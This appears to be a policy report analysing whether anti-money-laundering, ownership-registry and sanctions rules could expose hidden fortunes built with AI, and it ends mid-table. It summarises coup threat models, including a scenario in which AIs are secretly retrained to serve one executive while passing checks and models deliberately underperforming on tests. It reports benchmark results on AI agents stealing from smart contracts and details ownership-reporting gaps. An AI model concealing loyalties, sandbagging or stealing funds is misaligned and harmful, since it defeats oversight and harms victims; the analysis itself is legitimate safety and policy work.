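# How money-laundering, company-ownership and sanctions rules could expose or slow hidden AI wealth

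## The rules that tie money to people, and why hidden AI wealth would meet them

Anti-money-laundering (AML) laws require banks and other financial firms to identify their customers, watch transactions, keep records and report suspicions to the government. In the United States, most of these duties rest on the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) of 1970. *What is money laundering?*, a guide from the law firm Willkie, points out that the act is about disclosure, despite its name. Alongside AML laws, company-ownership registries record the people behind companies, and sanctions freeze the property of people on a government's list. Together, these rules give an investigator who finds an account or a company some chance of tracing it to a human being.

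Hidden AI wealth is money or assets that someone earns through AI while concealing the size, source or true owners from the public and the authorities. Concern about it comes from research on how advanced AI might let very few people gain power over everyone else. A group with such a fortune would still have to open accounts, pay suppliers and own things through companies, and in doing so it would meet rules that lawmakers wrote with drug traffickers, tax evaders and terrorists in mind. In this report, friction means anything that exposes, delays or deters the gathering and use of the wealth, or makes it more expensive.

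### Who the group might be, and what it could buy

Insiders at an AI developer are the obvious candidates to build hidden AI wealth. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sees the greatest danger of a coup in the leaders of frontier AI projects (those building the most advanced systems), along with heads of state and military officials. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that companies already use some models in-house without releasing them. An outside team with a strong private model, such as a trading firm or a small software company, could conceivably build hidden wealth too.

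These groups need money to different degrees. The head of a leading developer already directs an enormous amount of computing power, but an outside team has to buy it. Forethought cites a 2024 estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and that data centres could cost hundreds of billions.

The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs 1.5 million, but 80,000 Hours expects AI workforces to take over much of the work that now requires so many people. This would mostly make investigations harder, because fewer employees could talk to investigators. But spending would also shift toward chips, electricity and rented servers, which come from far fewer sellers.

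Money also buys companies, along with their factories, land and licences, and it buys influence. Forethought expects that a front-runner could extend a temporary lead by buying more chips or by lobbying for restrictions on competitors. 80,000 Hours imagines AI-run campaigns that target each member of Congress individually, offering money and AI help at the next election. Nearly all of these purchases involve a seller who wants to be paid through a bank, which is why financial rules are relevant.

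### Routes to power, with and without hidden money

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider what would happen if AI surpassed the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. If everyone had such systems, people could keep one another in check. Forethought gives two sets of reasons to expect that they won't.

Rising costs reduce the number of AI developers, governments may merge the projects that remain, and the first developer to automate AI research may pull far ahead of the rest. Managers within a company will restrict dangerous capabilities, but a chief executive can demand an exemption, and few employees may still have access once AI does the research. Those few could also hide how capable their systems are. When the report came out in April 2025, no rule required developers to disclose what their internal models could do, and a model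 with a secret loyalty could deliberately underperform on tests. The group might then design its own weapons, hack the military's, or plan better than everyone else in ordinary politics.

Money plays a modest part in this. In the report's scenario of a secret military build-up, a company raises trillions of dollars in revenue and investment and fills the country with factories and robots. The government knows about the fortune and tries to break the company up as a monopoly, but it doesn't foresee that the chief executive will order the robots to build an army of small drones.

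The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenarios, describes a scenario that needs even less money. In July 2027 the chief executive of a fictional developer, OpenBrain, fears that the government will push him aside. He has private access to a model that never refuses a request and keeps no logs, but the company's own monitoring stands in his way. In August he gets the permissions he lacks from a few compliant employees, on the pretext of a secret investigation into insider threats. Copies of the model then retrain OpenBrain's AIs on corrupted data, so that they appear to follow the company's published rules while serving him. Each generation passes this loyalty to the next. When a government committee takes formal control later that year, its members already rely on an AI that works for him. By early 2028 the President has also given him the computing power of OpenBrain's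 rivals.

He never needs a hidden account. The computers belong to his company, the accomplices don't want bribes, and a bank examiner who could see every payment would find nothing to report. The scenario makes strong assumptions. It assumes that developers can give AIs the goals they intend, that nobody can reliably check those goals afterwards, that one company has a commanding lead, and that its chief executive wants to take over. The AI Futures Project admits a tension between the first two. Its members' guesses for the chance that a chief executive becomes dictator through AI, if AI doesn't itself take over, range from 2% to 20%. These guesses are one team's intuitions, so they deserve limited weight.

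An appendix to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) also describes a purely economic route, by which a single company could come to own more than half of the world's physical capital (factories, machines, buildings), worth roughly $400 trillion in total. A company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months before its rivals caught up would have to double its holdings every month, since nine doublings would multiply them by 512. The appendix gives an expected doubling time nearer one year and so rates the outcome plausible but unlikely, though a later note raises the odds somewhat. Here too the company acts openly, lobbying the government and fighting antitrust cases as it grows.

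In these stories, the vast fortunes are public and the secret is in a training run. Financial rules matter only on the narrower set of routes that need concealed money. Those routes would suit a group that doesn't control a leading developer, or one whose purchases would provoke intervention if anyone could connect them to a single owner. Examples include a large share of the available chips, stakes in key suppliers and political spending. Forethought observes that anyone who tried to raise a private army today would be noticed and stopped long before it mattered. Fear of being stopped in the same way is a reason to hide a large buying programme.

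How likely such a case is depends on how strong AI gets. 80,000 Hours lists several reasons why power might stay distributed: capabilities may hit a ceiling, automated research may speed itself up only weakly, and regulators, voters and the press will defend their own position if they can tell what is going on. Hidden money seems to me most useful to a group with a medium-sized advantage. If its AI earns billions but can't hack an army or outwit a legislature, the group has to buy the power it can't seize.

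### Four sets of rules

A bank must first establish who a customer is and what the account is for, a check called know your customer (KYC). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act strengthened these duties and required closer scrutiny of foreign correspondent accounts and private banking, according to the FFIEC's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA)/Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Examination Manual*, the handbook that US bank examiners use. When a customer is a company, the customer due diligence (CDD) rule of 2016 requires banks, brokers and some other firms to identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it.

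Once the account is open, the bank monitors it. Financial firms report questionable transactions to the government in confidential suspicious activity reports (SARs). According to FFIEC, a bank must file one when it detects a known or suspected federal crime, or a suspicious transaction related to money laundering or a breach of the BSA. A customer's great wealth alone is not a reason to file. The reports go to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that also writes the AML rules. FinCEN leaves bank inspections to the federal banking agencies and helps police and prosecutors with their cases.

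Ownership registries start with a company and record who owns it. Someone who doesn't want to be linked to an asset can hold it through a shell company, which has little or no business of its own, or through a nominee, who appears as owner or director on another person's behalf. In the *Corporate Transparency Act* (CTA), passed in January 2021, the U.S. Congress recorded that Americans were forming more than two million corporations and limited liability companies a year and that most or all states did not ask who the beneficial owners were. The act created a government database of those owners. The Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN)* (2026) notes that this was the first federal requirement of its kind. The government began narrowing it in 2025 and made the change permanent in August 2026.

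Sanctions work differently because they start with a named target. OFAC, the Treasury office that runs the US sanctions lists, acts under the President's wartime and emergency powers and under specific statutes. Its main tool against a listed person is blocking, which freezes their property and bars anyone from dealing in it without a licence. Blocking can stop a fortune almost at once, but only if someone has already worked out whose it is. Sanctions law is separate from the BSA, but FFIEC has examiners review a bank's handling of both, and banks tend to manage compliance with the two together.

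The national laws draw on standards set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 founded in 1989. FATF (2012) publishes these standards as Recommendations, most recently amended in June 2026, which countries put into their own law in whatever form suits their legal system. It has extended them to cryptocurrency businesses and tightened the requirements on nominees. FATF has no police and passes no laws, so its leverage comes from the peer reviews of members that it organises under its mandate and from singling out countries with serious weaknesses. FATF (2026) adopted reports on Canada and Türkiye at its June meeting and keeps a public black list. According to the Bank of Mongolia's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*, nine regional bodies extend the same standards to more than 200 jurisdictions.

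### Laundering in three stages

Investigators divide money laundering into three steps, which the FFIEC says can happen at the same time. Placement brings criminal proceeds into the financial system, for instance by splitting cash into small deposits or mixing it with a shop's takings. Layering moves the money through many accounts, often at several institutions, until the paper trail is hard to follow. Integration gives the money a plausible origin, for example by buying and reselling property or securities, so that the owner can spend it openly.

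FFIEC calls placement the stage at which launderers are most vulnerable. Unlike drug money, AI earnings would normally arrive as electronic payments from customers, trading profits or cryptocurrency, with no cash to bring in. ACFCS, an association of financial-crime specialists, makes the general point that the classic model assumes a cash economy, a fixed order of steps and banks as the main channel, whereas modern schemes often begin without cash and look like legitimate business from the start. An investigator of hidden AI wealth would therefore lack the stage at which launderers have traditionally been easiest to catch, and would have to rely on the records that layering leaves at every firm the money passes through and on the owner's explanation for having it.

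A more basic mismatch is that laundering means processing the proceeds of a crime, so there has to be an underlying crime, called the predicate offence. Whether AI profits would count as criminal proceeds depends on how the group made them.

### The targets lawmakers had in mind

None of these rules targets private power. The BSA's purpose clause, *§5311. Declaration of purpose*, covers records useful in "criminal, tax, or regulatory investigations" and in intelligence work against terrorism, tracking money with a criminal source or a criminal or terrorist purpose, and assessing the risks of laundering, terrorist finance, tax evasion and fraud. The *Corporate Transparency Act* cites much the same crimes to explain why hidden ownership is a problem, and adds the financing of weapons proliferation. OFAC targets foreign countries, terrorists, drug traffickers and proliferators. The 2012 revision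 of the FATF standards also extended the international list by making tax crimes predicate offences, according to *What are the international standards for AML/CFT?* from APG, the Asia/Pacific regional body.

These rules do not target a very rich person who pays tax, commits no crime and serves no hostile state, however much influence the money might buy. A bank that has verified such a customer and found the business lawful has done its job. The rules could still reveal much about a group that fits this description, because any investigator with legal access can use the same records, and "regulatory" is a broad word. But that would be a by-product, since somebody would have to search the records for something the system was not designed to find.

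### Four kinds of friction

Exposure means that the public, or an authority able to act, learns a fact the group wanted to hide about the fortune's size, source or ownership. Exposure can be partial. A suspicious activity report (SAR), for example, gives FinCEN only what one bank noticed about one customer.

Delay is time the group loses, for example when a bank refuses an account or holds a payment while it asks questions. It can occur without exposure, since the bank may never learn what it has held up. The detection lag is the time between the start of a concealed scheme and the moment an authority able to act learns of it, during which the group can spend. In the scenarios, OpenBrain's chief executive needs about a month, and the company in Forethought's calculation has nine months. On such schedules, a payment held for six weeks could matter more than a conviction five years later. If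 AI progress is slower, slow investigations regain much of their value.

Costs include fees for advisers and intermediaries, worse prices, and money that sits idle. Their effect depends on the size of the fortune, since costs that would ruin an ordinary fraudster might be negligible for a group with billions.

Deterrence is the hardest of the four to observe, because a scheme that nobody starts leaves no record. FFIEC describes a sound compliance programme as "critical in deterring and preventing" laundering, but this states the programme's purpose without measuring its effect. Deterrence can also backfire, because a group that fears the banks may not give up but turn to a route like the one at OpenBrain, where there is no money to find.

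## Establish how the money was made

An investigator who finds a large unexplained fortune has to establish where it came from, because the laws that apply depend on the source. Laundering offences almost always require criminal proceeds. The duties to identify customers and report suspicions do not, so a bank employee who finds a payment suspicious must report it even without knowing whether a crime lies behind it. According to *Money Laundering Offences*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, an employee of a regulated firm who fails to report a suspicion can get up to five years in prison, even if nobody can show that laundering took place.

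A fortune with a lawful source still leaves records at banks and may still prompt reports. But prosecutors can't use their main charge, money laundering, or the confiscation that a conviction for it allows.

### What a US prosecutor has to prove

The main US offence is in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1956*, usually called section 1956. Its central provision has four elements:

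1. The defendant carried out, or tried to carry out, a financial transaction. Almost any payment, sale, loan or gift that touches interstate or foreign commerce will do.
2. The money really was the proceeds of a "specified unlawful activity", meaning a crime on the statute's list of predicate offences.
3. The defendant knew that the money came from some felony, though not necessarily which one.
4. The defendant meant to promote another listed crime or to evade tax, or knew that the transaction was designed to avoid a reporting requirement or to hide the money's nature, location, source, ownership or control.

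The maximum penalty for money laundering is 20 years in prison and a fine of $500,000 or twice the value of the property involved, whichever is greater. The law covers the proceeds of more than 250 crimes, including computer fraud, wire fraud, foreign bribery, sanctions violations and criminal copyright infringement. Copyright infringement could conceivably matter for a model trained on pirated books, although a prosecutor would have to show that the copying was criminal and that the profits came from it.

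Concealment has to be a purpose of the transaction. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Money Laundering* (2026), the Supreme Court found in *Cuellar* (2008) that smuggling hidden cash out of the country was not enough without a design to disguise who owned it or where it came from. Spending dirty money isn't enough either. But courts accept unusual secrecy, or the use of third parties to hide the real owner, as evidence of such a design. The companies and nominees around a hidden AI fortune would therefore make the fourth element fairly easy to prove, but they would not help prove the second.

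The statute applies broadly once there is an underlying crime. Since 2009, "proceeds" has included gross receipts as well as profit, which matters for an AI business that spends most of its revenue on computing. A transfer of clean money also counts if it is part of the same plan as a linked transfer of dirty money. A court can freeze a defendant's US property before trial to secure a judgment. It can also appoint a receiver, who may ask FinCEN and foreign governments what else the defendant owns, so one provable charge could expose much of the rest of a fortune.

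One part of section 1956 covers anyone who sends money into or out of the United States intending to promote a listed crime. The Congressional Research Service confirms that the money need not come from an unlawful source. A group that lawfully earned a billion dollars with a trading model would be laundering money if it wired some abroad to bribe an official for a power-plant licence, or to pay hackers to break into a rival's systems. The same 20-year maximum sentence would apply. Wiring the money abroad just to keep it private is not laundering, so an investigator must already know what the money is for to use this provision.

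The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1957*, or section 1957, drops the fourth element instead. It makes it a crime to knowingly put more than $10,000 of criminal proceeds through a bank or other financial institution for any purpose except paying for a criminal defence. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. If a group buys chips and electricity, nearly every invoice would exceed $10,000, and a supplier who knew that the money was criminal would also be at risk.

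Prosecutors use section 1956 far more often than section 1957. TRAC's *Laundering of monetary instruments*, a tally of federal cases, lists 370 prosecutions and 308 convictions under section 1956 in the first half of fiscal year 2026. The companion tally for section 1957, TRAC's *Engaging in monetary transactions in property derived from specified unlawful activity*, lists 12 prosecutions and 22 convictions.

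### Unpaid tax

Someone who earns money lawfully and then hides it is most likely to break tax law. According to an American Bar Association article, tax evasion has never been a predicate offence for money laundering in the United States. Prosecutors have sometimes charged mail or wire fraud instead. Both are predicate offences, and a false tax return is usually sent by post or over a network.

Appeal courts have disagreed about whether tax saved through crime counts as criminal proceeds. The Eleventh Circuit held that it did not in a case about Florida shops that had employed undocumented workers off the books. It reasoned that the money from selling a pair of jeans is the proceeds of the sale, not of the labour that made the jeans. The Third Circuit, in a case about a supermarket chain in the Virgin Islands, held that tax kept back through false returns was the proceeds of mail fraud.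 The 2009 definition of proceeds supports the Third Circuit's view, since it covers property "retained" through crime, including money that was lawful to begin with.

The Justice Department has limited its own use of the argument. A 2014 directive tells prosecutors not to turn an ordinary tax case about legal income into a fraud case, and not to seize lawfully earned pay whose only link to crime is the tax owed on it. But in a case that grew out of the Panama Papers, the leaked files of a law firm that set up offshore companies, the government charged a US taxpayer and his accountant under the cross-border provision. That provision doesn't require proceeds, so the dispute between the courts didn't affect the case. Both men pleaded guilty to laundering charges in February 2020.

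A group that moved AI profits offshore and filed false returns could face the same charge. If it filed accurate returns, the tax authority would know its income but the public would not, and prosecutors would have no tax crime on which to base a case.

### Wider definitions in the EU and UK

European law follows the FATF standards in counting tax crimes as predicate offences. The OECD's *Fighting Tax Crime* groups countries by how they define predicate offences. Some, such as Germany, list them; Austria sets a threshold of seriousness; and the UK, France and Italy count every crime.

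The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/1673 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) covers laundering the proceeds of any offence with a maximum sentence of more than a year. It also covers the proceeds of fraud, theft, tax crimes, insider trading, cybercrime and, since 2024, sanctions violations, whatever the maximum sentence. Buying or using property counts as laundering if the person knew when they received it that it came from crime. Prosecutors don't need an earlier conviction for the underlying crime or proof of every detail of it.

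The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Evaluation* (2026) found that, in practice, some member states don't treat unpaid tax as property that can be laundered, because they see it as only a saved expense. Several national courts also still require strong proof of a specific crime, which makes complex cross-border cases particularly hard to prosecute.

The UK's *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* avoids the first problem by treating a financial advantage from crime as money of equal value. Willkie gives revenue from criminal tax evasion as an example of criminal property. The act also requires less knowledge than US law does, since a defendant need only suspect that the property is a benefit from crime.

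A British prosecutor doesn't have to identify the crime, either. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, it is enough that the circumstances create an "irresistible inference" that the property came from crime. Relevant evidence includes complicated audit trails, unexplained profits and the lack of any legitimate explanation. A tiny company with sudden, enormous earnings and several layers of ownership might match much of that description. If its money really came from trading, it could defeat the inference by producing the trading records, but the authorities would then learn what it was hiding, even without a conviction.

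### Five possible sources

The table follows US law and applies these rules to the main ways a group could make money with AI. "Cross-border rule" means the part of section 1956 that covers lawful money.

| Source | Laws that apply | Who would first hold a record | Is secrecy itself unlawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful trading profit | Tax and securities law; the cross-border rule if the money is meant to promote a listed crime | Broker or exchange | No, apart from specific disclosure duties |
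| Lawful product or service income | Tax and business law; the cross-border rule, as above | Customers and payment firms | No, apart from specific disclosure duties |
| Diverted company funds or computing power | Theft, embezzlement or wire fraud; laundering law for the proceeds | The company, in its accounts and server logs | Usually, because the insider is deceiving the company |
| Fraud | Wire, mail or securities fraud; laundering law | Victims and their banks | Yes, moving the proceeds to hide them is laundering |
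| Theft by hacking | Computer fraud; laundering law | The victim and, for cryptocurrency, the public blockchain | Yes, moving the proceeds to hide them is laundering |

The disclosure duties in the first two rows are narrow. For instance, US taxpayers must report their foreign bank accounts, and an investor who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must disclose it publicly. Neither rule requires anyone to publish their total wealth.

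Trading profit moves from the first row toward the criminal rows if it depends on insider trading. Michael, Griswold and colleagues explain in *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information* that insider trading differs from a lawful informational edge because it involves a breach of duty.

Diverted computing power is the hardest case to classify. Suppose an employee secretly runs the company's unreleased model at night to trade on a private account. A defence lawyer could borrow the reasoning about the jeans and argue that the profits are the proceeds of trading, not of the computing that guided it. The prosecutor could answer that the 2009 definition covers property obtained from crime "directly or indirectly". If the insider is a chief executive with authority to decide how the computers are used, it may be unclear whether anything was diverted. That would depend on the company's internal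 permissions, which outsiders rarely see.

### What AI has stolen in tests

The clearest public figures on AI's earning power concern theft. In December 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, published SCONE-bench, which tests whether AI agents can steal from smart contracts, the blockchain programs that hold and move cryptocurrency without human involvement. Their code is public and a flaw can let an outsider withdraw the money, so researchers can put a dollar value on each flaw. In November 2025 an attacker used a rounding error in one such application, Balancer, to steal over $120 million.

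The benchmark has 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each one, the researchers simulated the blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment. They gave the agent the contract's source code, programming tools, a million tokens of working capital and an hour to write a program that would make a profit of at least 0.1 tokens. Ten models, with eight attempts each, together exploited 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated money.

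Because the models may have read about many of these attacks in training, the researchers looked separately at contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together broke 19 of them, or 56%, for up to $4.6 million. Two contracts accounted for 92% of that amount.

In all these cases, someone already knew that the contract had a flaw. To test whether an agent could still profit if it had to find the flaws itself, Xiao and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each agent found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's run cost $3,476, so it would have made a profit of about $218. Four days after the discovery, a real attacker exploited one of the two flaws and took about $1,000.

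Results improved quickly. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in May 2026 with 12 attacks from that year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview broke all 12 contracts and took $35 million in simulation, about 75% more than the next-best model. Takings had doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. The sample was small, and every contract again had a known flaw. But the result is half a year old, and Cheng and colleagues expected models of this strength to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

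These sums would make a few thieves rich, but they are small compared with the cost of frontier AI. Even the $550.1 million, which draws on six years of attacks, would not pay for a billion-dollar training run. Better models can't remove that limit on their own, because Xiao and colleagues found that the takings depended mainly on how much money a contract held and had no meaningful link to the complexity of its code.

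Lawful earnings matter more here and are much harder to measure. A firm whose model beats the market has good reason to keep its returns private, since competitors would try to copy it. The firms that advertise their results are probably the more successful ones. SCONE-bench is a poor guide to trading profits, because the first person to exploit a flawed contract can take the money, whereas a trader needs someone to sell and pushes the price up by buying. It is uncertain how much a strong private model could earn in the markets, but it could be far more than the amounts stolen in these tests.

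### A fortune with no crime behind it

Stealing crypto would be a bad choice for a group that wants to stay hidden, although the Bloomberg columnist Levine (2025) jokes in *AI Can Steal Crypto Now* that a superintelligence asked how to make money ought to answer "steal everyone's crypto". Theft creates a victim with a reason to call the police, and it gives prosecutors the predicate offence they need.

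The more dangerous group may be one that uses its own AI model to trade, pays its taxes, answers its bank's questions truthfully and spreads its assets over many companies so that outsiders can't add them up. Because it would have no criminal proceeds and promote no crime, it would fall outside the American, British and EU laundering offences. Its lawyers and accountants would be doing ordinary work, so a worried employee would have no offence to report and a prosecutor would have no accomplice to persuade to cooperate. The tax authority might know the group's income, the broker its trades and the banks its owners, without any of them having a reason to combine what they know.

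A group might not be able to keep this up for years, because hiding ownership often involves a lie somewhere, such as on a tax return or a loan application. A fraudulent loan application is itself on the section 1956 list. But such a lie would not make all the earlier earnings criminal. Prosecutors could charge the lie and go after whatever the group gained or kept by it, which might be a small part of the fortune. A group with billions could also afford advisers who know when it can legally stay silent.

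Spending the money might expose a group more than earning it. A group that wants power may eventually pay for bribes or break-ins, and if it sends money across the US border to do so, it can be charged with laundering even if it earned the money lawfully. But by then it may have had years to build its fortune, and an investigator would still have to connect the payment to the crime.

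## See what a bank learns when an account is opened

Suppose a two-month-old US company applies for a bank account and expects to receive $300 million in its first year. The money will come from a private AI model, and the people behind the company would rather stay anonymous. Even if all the money is lawful, the bank has to ask questions before opening the account.

FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* lists four duties for a bank: identify its customer, identify the people behind a customer that is a company, understand the purpose of the relationship well enough to build a risk profile, and monitor the account from then on. The first three determine what the bank's file contains when the account is opened, though the law leaves much of that to the bank.

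### The bank's questions

A company opening an account gives the bank its name, address and tax number. The bank also needs the name, date of birth, address and identification number of each beneficial owner. According to FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), the bank gets these details from whoever opens the account on the company's behalf. That person may not be an owner, and the bank doesn't have to contact the owners.

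The bank does have to verify the beneficial owners' identities. FFIEC's *Beneficial Ownership Requirements for Legal Entity Customers*, a chapter of the bank examiners' manual, sets the standard at a "reasonable belief" that the bank knows who they are. A photocopied passport can be enough, and the bank may finish the check within a reasonable time after the account opens. Each bank writes its own procedures for when to refuse, restrict or close an account, or file a SAR, if it can't form that belief. A refusal would delay the group, although it could apply to another bank.

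These checks confirm that a person called Jane Smith exists, but the bank need not check that she owns the company. FinCEN lets the bank rely on what the company's representative says about the owners, unless the bank knows of facts that cast doubt on it. The company must not name a nominee as an owner, but the bank may have no way of recognising one. The representative must certify the details, however, so lying could lead to criminal charges even if the money came from a legal source.

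Next, the bank establishes what the account is for. It uses this to set a baseline, such as the number of wire transfers to expect in a month, and compares later activity with it. For a low-risk customer, it may infer the purpose from the type of account. FinCEN doesn't require banks to ask every customer about expected activity, search the news for their names or give them a risk score. A bank would presumably not treat a new company expecting $300 million as low-risk. A cautious bank would want to see contracts, accounts or trading statements, but each bank decides how much to check.

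| Question | Does US law require the bank to ask? |
|---|---|
| What is the company? | Yes |
| Who owns 25% or more of it? | Yes, apart from some excluded customers and accounts |
| Who runs it? | Yes, but one person is enough |
| What is the account for? | The bank must understand this, but may infer it for low-risk customers |
| How risky is the customer? | The bank must build a risk profile, but needs no formal rating |
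| Where will the deposits come from? | Only for certain accounts; otherwise bank policy, according to risk |
| How did the owners become rich? | No general duty; bank policy, according to risk |

FinCEN tells institutions to keep the ownership form rather than send it in, so no central collection of these forms exists. The bank must keep the identifying details until five years after the account closes. FinCEN can ask banks across the country whether they hold accounts for a named suspect, but the rule on those requests doesn't require them to report the beneficial owners of a matching account. An investigator who wants that information has to know which bank to approach. Even then, the bank may have no owners on file for a company that opened its account before 11 May 2018, when the duty to identify them took effect.

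### Where the money comes from

Banks distinguish between the source of funds, meaning where a particular deposit came from, and the source of wealth, meaning how the customer became rich. Asking about the source of wealth is more revealing for hidden AI wealth, because the answer could lead beyond a single account.

The clearest US duty to ask about a customer's money applies to private banking, the personal service banks offer wealthy clients. If such an account requires at least $1 million in deposits and has a non-US owner, the bank must find out where the deposits come from. The rule doesn't cover a company whose owners are all American, so a bank will ask about that company's wealth only if its own policy calls for it.

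British and EU law go further in some cases. Banks there must establish both the source of funds and the source of wealth of senior politicians and other holders of high public office. An EU regulation that applies from July 2027 also requires banks to obtain extra information on the source of funds when they provide personalised services for assets of at least €5 million to a higher-risk client worth at least €50 million. This comes closer to covering hidden AI wealth than anything in the American rules, but it applies only if the bank has already judged the relationship to be higher-risk.

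The company could truthfully answer that it trades for its own account and produce its broker's statements. The bank would then learn how much this company earns and that the income has a lawful explanation. But it would have little reason to ask how good the model is, and it might never hear of other companies with the same owners.

The group's success might attract attention, since large, steady profits at a firm with hardly any staff can resemble an investment fraud. Trading records would show whether the profits were real, though a bank that wanted the deposits might accept a less complete explanation. The rule that banks must understand their customers doesn't specify how much proof is enough.

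### Five partners with 20% each

*Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, the regulation's online text at eCFR, gives the CDD rule's two tests for a beneficial owner. The ownership test covers everyone who directly or indirectly owns 25% or more of the company. The control test covers one person with significant responsibility for running it, such as the chief executive. Since at most four people can each own 25%, a company has between one and five beneficial owners.

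If four partners own 25% each, the bank must identify all four, plus a manager if none of them fills that role. If a fifth partner joins and each holds 20%, nobody meets the ownership test, so the bank records only one manager, who may be one of the five or someone they hired. The file would be complete and correct even though it left out at least four of the five owners.

The threshold is a percentage, so it applies regardless of how much a stake is worth. If the company were worth $10 billion, each partner's $2 billion stake would go unrecorded, but someone who owned a quarter of a corner shop would have to provide a passport number.

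Stakes held through other companies count too. In an example from FinCEN, four people own a customer through two holding companies. Betty has 20% through one and 16⅔% through the other, so she qualifies with 36⅔%. Allan qualifies with 30%. Carl and Diane, with 16⅔% each, do not qualify, so the bank need not identify the owners of a third of the company. Longer chains of companies make this arithmetic much harder to check.

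Five genuine partners aren't evading the rule, but it does cover sham ones. It counts ownership through any "arrangement, understanding, relationship or otherwise", so if four of the five hold their shares for the fifth, the company must name the fifth as the owner. FFIEC adds that bank staff who suspect shareholders of trying to stay under the threshold may have to file a SAR.

A bank may set a lower ownership threshold for customers it considers risky. FinCEN accepts that this may be warranted, but also that a bank may reasonably prefer closer monitoring instead, so an investigator can't count on finding the smaller owners. The manager is still a useful lead, because FinCEN expects the manager to be a senior official who knows the company's daily business, and such a person would probably know who hired them.

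### Funds, trusts and financed computers

A group that makes its money by trading might well do so through an investment fund, and banks often don't have to apply the ownership test to funds. Under the eCFR text, neither investment advisers registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, nor the funds they advise are "legal entity customers". A bank that opens an account for such a fund therefore doesn't have to identify anyone under the CDD rule. If the fund's operator or adviser isn't one of the excluded institutions, the bank applies only the control test.

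FinCEN's reasons for this are that regulators already hold information on the excluded firms and that investors move in and out of funds too often for banks to keep track. Both reasons make sense for a fund with hundreds of outside investors, but they are weaker for one that manages the money of five insiders. A registered adviser's public filings name its main owners, so an investigator should start there, but the filings don't list the investors in each fund.

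Trusts leave a different gap. When a trust owns 25% or more of a company, the bank records the trustee as the owner and doesn't have to identify the trust's beneficiaries. If the trustee is a law firm, the bank may not get any human's name from the ownership test. It still has to identify a manager of the company under the control test.

Under one exemption, a lender doesn't have to identify a company's owners when it opens an account solely to finance equipment, pays the seller directly and rules out cash refunds. FinCEN's examples of such equipment include computers, and the exemption has no upper limit on value. It exists because these accounts are thought to carry little risk of money laundering. That is sensible for farm machinery and photocopiers, but the wording also seems to cover a large order of AI servers. The lender must still identify the company and report suspicions, and before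 lending millions it would probably examine the borrower closely for its own protection.

### The changes of 2026

The CDD rule used to require banks to check a company's owners again every time it opened another account. FinCEN lifted that requirement on 13 February 2026. A bank now has to identify the owners only when a company opens its first account there, when the bank knows of facts that cast doubt on the earlier information, or when its own risk procedures call for a new check. Banks may still check at every account opening.

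On 17 November FinCEN proposed to make the relief a permanent part of the rule, with comments due by 19 January 2027. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, describes two other proposed changes. Banks would be explicitly allowed to ask about owners' immigration status and right to work when other risk factors warrant it. They could no longer accept, in place of a Social Security number, the individual taxpayer identification number that the tax authority issues to people who can't get one. Both changes would implement an executive order that links unlawful immigration to financial crime.

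None of this would do much to expose hidden AI wealth. The proposal doesn't cover the five partners who each own 20%, and it adds no general duty for banks to ask how owners became rich.

Banks argue for the relief by saying they learned almost nothing new from the repeated checks. They had complained about the redundancy since the rule took effect, according to Davis Polk's *FinCEN streamlines CDD requirements, reducing compliance burden for covered financial institutions*. The FDIC (2026), a federal bank supervisor, argues that more flexibility lets banks concentrate on the greatest threats.

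How much work the change saves is unclear. Gayed (2026) reports in *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times*, an article for investors, that FinCEN estimated about 5.46 million new company accounts a year by multiplying 14,554 institutions by 1.5 accounts per business day and 250 business days. FinCEN concedes that it had little evidence for the 1.5. The total also includes first accounts, which still need a check. FinCEN published no dollar estimate of the savings.

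The first objection is that a company can change owners without its bank noticing. The original rule, in the Federal Register's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016), already required banks to update their information when they noticed something relevant, such as a large and unexplained rise in activity. But a company that told its bank to expect $300 million has explained the rise in advance. If its founder then sells most of the shares, the payments may look the same as before. Previously, the bank would have had an occasion to ask about ownership when the company next opened an account.

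The timing strengthens this objection. Sanneh (2026), in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*, notes that the rewrite comes after the administration eliminated most reporting of US company ownership to the government. Davis Polk explains that Congress had told FinCEN to remove duplication between the banks' checks and the new government database. Most US companies are now outside that database, so the bank's record often doesn't duplicate anything in it.

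Still, the practical loss is probably small. Since 2018 a bank had been able to reuse its earlier information if the customer confirmed, even orally, that it was still correct. The main loss is that confirmation, which could have mattered in an investigation because it was a dated statement that someone might later prove false. The relief also applies only within a single institution, so a group that opens accounts at ten banks must still identify its owners to each of them.

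### Who has to check at all

The rules cover banks better than any other part of the system. The table shows how US rules apply to the main professions and firms that a group might deal with.

| Gatekeeper | Duty to check customers |
|---|---|
| Banks and credit unions | Full AML programme, including the CDD rule's owner tests |
| Securities brokers, mutual funds and futures brokers | The same |
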